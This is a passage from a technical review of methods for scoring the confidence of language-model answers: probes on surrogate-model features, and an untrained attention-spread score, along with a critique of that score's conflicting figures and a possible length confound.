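Srey and colleagues also tested whether probes can use features from a model other than the one that wrote the text. They gave one model's claims to a second model, a surrogate whose internal activity they could read, and applied probes trained on the surrogate's features. The ensemble in the table averages three probes that use Internal Variance, the lookback ratio and a summary of token probabilities at every layer.

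| Text written by | Features from | Internal Variance | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 12B | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 4B | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 8B | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Features from a 4-billion-parameter surrogate model worked at least as well as features from the model that wrote the text, even when that model was three times the surrogate's size. Scores based on the surrogate's features need no access to the writing model's internal states, as with the separate tool model in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*. The choice of surrogate still matters. Gemma's features worked less well on Qwen's text than those of either Qwen model, and Gemma's lookback probe fell to 0.44.

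### An average that needs no training

Since probes with one input often get the direction wrong, a feature whose direction is known in advance could avoid training altogether. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, propose one based on attention. At each token, an attention head assigns weights $p_j$ to the tokens it can see, and the weights add up to 1. They measure how widely the head spreads its attention with

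$$s=1-\sum_j p_j^2$$

This is 0 if all the weight is on one token and 0.75 if four tokens share it equally. It also equals the trace of the softmax Jacobian, which measures how sensitive the weights are to changes in the scores they are computed from.

Ostmeier's team reasoned that training settles the attention patterns behind well-learned associations, so answers produced with widely spread attention should be less reliable. To check this, they compared successive training checkpoints of a small model, OLMo-2-1B. Attention became slightly more concentrated for trivia questions the model had just learned to answer, relative to other questions. This supports the link with learning, but the change was small and doesn't show that settled attention makes an answer correct.

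They then averaged the spread over all heads and used it as a confidence score, with no training. Its AUROC averaged 0.736 across five models and five datasets, the best of the seven untrained scores they compared. They also trained a probe with a separate weight for each head, using up to 30,000 examples per dataset. On the dataset it was trained on, the probe had an AUROC of 0.867, clearly better than the untrained score. On other datasets, the two differed by only 0.001, so the learned weights made almost no difference there.

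The comparison with hidden states is less clear because the paper's figures conflict. It reports an AUROC of 0.739 for last-layer hidden-state probes on unfamiliar datasets. But it also reports that their AUROC is 0.868 on familiar data and falls by 0.299 in transfer, which would leave about 0.57.

Length could explain some of the untrained score's success. The score did best on competition mathematics (0.88) and medical exam questions (0.81), and scored between 0.63 and 0.69 on the other three datasets. On the medical questions, most of the models wrote several hundred tokens of reasoning. A head can spread its attention more widely when there are more tokens. Ostmeier and colleagues also removed answers cut off by the token limit from the training data but not from the test data. Cut-off answers are long and usually wrong, so the score could detect them without measuring how well the model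 had learned anything. None of the nine comparison methods used length alone. The score was also weaker on Llama 3.1 8B, the only one of the five models that wrote no separate reasoning before its answers.
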